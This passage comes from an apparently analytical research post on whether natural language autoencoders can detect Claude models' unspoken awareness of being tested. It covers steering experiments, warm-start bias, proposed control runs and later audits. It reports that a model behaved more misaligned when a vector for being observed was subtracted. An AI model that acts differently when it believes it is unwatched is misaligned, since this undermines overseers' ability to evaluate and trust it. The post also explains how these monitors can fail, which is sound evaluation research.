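The deployment data included ordinary traffic and conversations flagged for harmful content or jailbreak attempts. The flagged conversations can resemble alignment tests, but the NLA measure was low on them too. This counts against the idea that the verbalizer mentions tests whenever a request looks harmful.

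**Steering.** They subtracted the model's activations on a matched control prompt from its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested. They then added this difference to the activations at every layer, or subtracted it, while the model responded. Adding it raised the NLA measure and subtracting it lowered the measure on all six evaluations they tried, even GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions on which the model voiced no suspicion of being tested.

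They also re-analysed transcripts from the earlier audit of Opus 4.6, which had subtracted such vectors at increasing strengths on nine alignment evaluations. On six, the model showed almost no awareness even before subtraction. On the other three, both the NLA measure and spoken awareness fell steadily as the strength increased.

Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. One GPQA question about identifying a compound became a message from someone who had "just synthesized" it in the lab and wanted help. The NLA measure was equal or lower with the rewritten prompts on all eleven, although several differences were within noise.

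Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect unspoken evaluation awareness. They caution that the measure is useful only for comparisons, so a rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

### Where the warm start could enter

Suppose the warm start had taught the verbalizer to mention tests slightly more often for every activation, raising the rate per explanation by 0.12 percentage points. By the formula above, the measured rate would rise from 4% to 9.5% for coding traffic and from 26% to about 30% for SWE-bench Verified. Both rates would be too high, but the gap between them would hardly change. A uniform bias can't explain why the measure differs between tests and real use, or why it falls when Claude rewrites a prompt.

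A bias that depends on the text could explain both results. If the verbalizer had learned to write "evaluation" or "benchmark" for text that resembles an exam, an extra half a percentage point on such text alone would raise the rate from 4% to about 25%. Rewriting a prompt as a casual message would remove the exam-like features, and so the mentions of tests. Steering towards testing could move the activations closer to those of texts about tests, which would make the verbalizer mention tests more often.

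The teacher's prompt gives some reason to suspect this kind of bias, because it refers to "domain/genre signals" and to what a model must be "thinking about". A teacher following that prompt might well have called a page of multiple-choice questions a benchmark. The verbalizer would then have learned to use that label, in wording that sounds like a report of the model's thoughts.

The six published examples of flagged explanations fit this account. One reads "genre is 2024 LLM evaluation/benchmark context", and others refer to a "swebench task format" and a "GPQA-style question". All six classify the text or the task without attributing a suspicion to the model. One explanation that the grader did not flag described a GPQA answer as "Indian chemistry exam format". That also identifies the text as an exam, so whether the grader counts a transcript as aware can depend on which exam the verbalizer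 names.

The published results do not test this hypothesis. It fits the sentence about a constructed scenario less well, because that sentence is more than a genre label. The verbalizer could have learned such language from the small share of warm-start texts based on transcripts of earlier Claude models. It could also have added the suspicion on its own, since it began as a copy of a model that sometimes voices suspicion in this same test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer has little room to add inferences because it receives only one activation, but "multiple-choice chemistry" to "benchmark" is a very short inference.

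### What the evidence reaches

The results could support three conclusions, each stronger than the one before:

1. The activations differ between the conditions.
2. The activations encode that the text looks like a test.
3. The model believes that it is being tested.

The evidence shows that the activations differ. They are the only input to the verbalizer that varies between transcripts, so it could not produce reliably different explanations if they were the same. This result is modest because any two kinds of text produce different activations.

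The activations probably encode a resemblance to a test, but this has not been established. The steering results support it, because the added vector came from a prompt about testing. However, the researchers steered the model while it wrote new responses, which may also have changed the style of those responses. Anthropic later reported that a vector contrasting testing with conversation may also make a model more conversational and friendly. A stricter experiment would feed the model the same finished transcript with and without the vector, so that only the activations differed.

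Explanations that name the right benchmark are also some evidence that the model knows it is being tested, since the verbalizer must have got some clue to the benchmark from the activation. But the clue may be only the subject and layout of the question, with the verbalizer inferring the rest. In that case the activation would contain features typical of a test without representing the text as a test.

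The evidence does not show that the model believes it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that a state encoding benchmark formatting, or the artificiality of a prompt, would respond the same way to all three manipulations. One could try to distinguish belief from a response to the prompt's appearance by keeping the exam question fixed and changing the conversation before it. In one version, a student has spent ten messages discussing tomorrow's homework. In the other, the earlier messages are equally long but give no reason for the question. If the NLA mentioned tests equally often in both, it would probably be describing the question's format. If it mentioned them much less often after the homework discussion, its reports would depend on more than format.

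A belief should also affect what the model does. In its June 2026 audit of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic subtracted three vectors related to evaluation awareness and measured how misaligned behaviour changed. Subtracting a vector for behaving differently when observed had the clearest effect, reducing the model's stated awareness of being evaluated and increasing misaligned behaviour. Subtracting the vector that contrasted testing with conversation had no more effect than subtracting unrelated control vectors. This suggests that some representations connected with being observed influence behaviour, but the experiment used a different model and did not test whether an NLA describes those representations correctly.

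### Runs that would measure the warm start's part

Three runs would show how much the warm start contributes. Each would use the same transcripts and token positions as the original measurement.

| Run | Result that points to the warm start | How the result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Use the verbalizer as it was at the end of the warm start | The gap between tests and real use is already as large as in the finished NLA | The early verbalizer may already be reading the activations correctly |
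| Train an NLA with no language about genre or thinking in the teacher's prompt | The gap shrinks | The NLA may describe tests in words that the grader doesn't count |
| Train an NLA on warm-start texts that never mention tests | Reports of tests disappear | The NLA may have lost the ability to report them |

The warm-start checkpoint is the natural one to examine first, because doing so requires no new training. If the gap were small at that checkpoint and grew during reconstruction training, imitation of the teacher could not explain all of it. A researcher with access to the teacher's texts could also count how often they mention tests, exams or benchmarks for each kind of document.

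The most informative change would be to remove every training pair that mentions tests. Deleting only the words would teach the verbalizer to describe exam pages without calling them exams. If the finished NLA still reported tests, the idea must have come from the activation, the verbalizer's own knowledge, or both, rather than from the teacher's texts. If it stopped reporting them, the researchers could steer the target model strongly towards testing as a positive control, to check whether the NLA can still report tests at all.

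These comparisons need more than 50 transcripts per condition. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 4% and 9.5%, a study with separate samples needs about 330 transcripts in each group. Giving both verbalizers the same activations should reduce that number.

The nearest published experiment is *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, which changed only the teacher's texts but did not measure evaluation awareness. Its design would suit a first attempt on a small model, if that model's NLA distinguishes exam questions from ordinary text.

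### Later audits

Anthropic's later audits do not appear to include any of these runs, but the audit of Mythos 5 did improve the measurement. It sampled 300 tokens per transcript and reported the percentage of explanations that showed awareness. With this measure, an extra 0.12 percentage points of false mentions would raise the result by only 0.12 points, instead of more than doubling the number of flagged transcripts.

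The same audit compared the NLA with two other measures. One used probes built from pairs of contrasting prompts. The other asked the model at the end of each transcript how likely the transcript was to be a synthetic evaluation. All three measures distinguished tests from real use, but they correlated only weakly with each other. They disagreed most about tests built from real Claude Code sessions. The probes scored these tests about the same as actual sessions, while the NLA and the model's own ratings were markedly higher.

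The probes never learned from a teacher's descriptions, so the disagreement could reflect a bias in the NLA, but the probes could also be missing something. The model's ratings agree with the NLA here, but the whole transcript was available to the model when it gave them, so they could reflect clues it didn't detect earlier.

A related analysis gives better evidence that such reports do not come entirely from the warm start. Anthropic looked for signs that an earlier version of Mythos 5 expected a grader to score its work during training. Within one group of coding environments, probes for this expectation gave higher scores to the transcripts in which the NLA had reported it. A warm-start habit unrelated to what the probes detect would not produce that agreement, though both methods could be responding to the same features of the text.

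By September 2026, Anthropic was giving NLA explanations to an investigator model that reviewed whole transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.1. In one simulated conversation, a user became heavily dependent on Mythos 5.1 for emotional support. Neither side mentioned graders, but the explanations described "a reward-model scoring example" and a synthetic conversation under evaluation. They were right that the conversation was synthetic, even though it looked nothing like an exam. An auditor would need the NLA's explanations of similar conversations with real users to judge whether the NLA just attaches this description to conversations of this kind.

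Differences in warm start could also distort comparisons between models. According to cheema, awareness of a test seemed to shape a choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. If the explainers behind these figures had different warm starts, part of the increase could come from the explainers. Running the old and new warm-start recipes on the same model would show how much.
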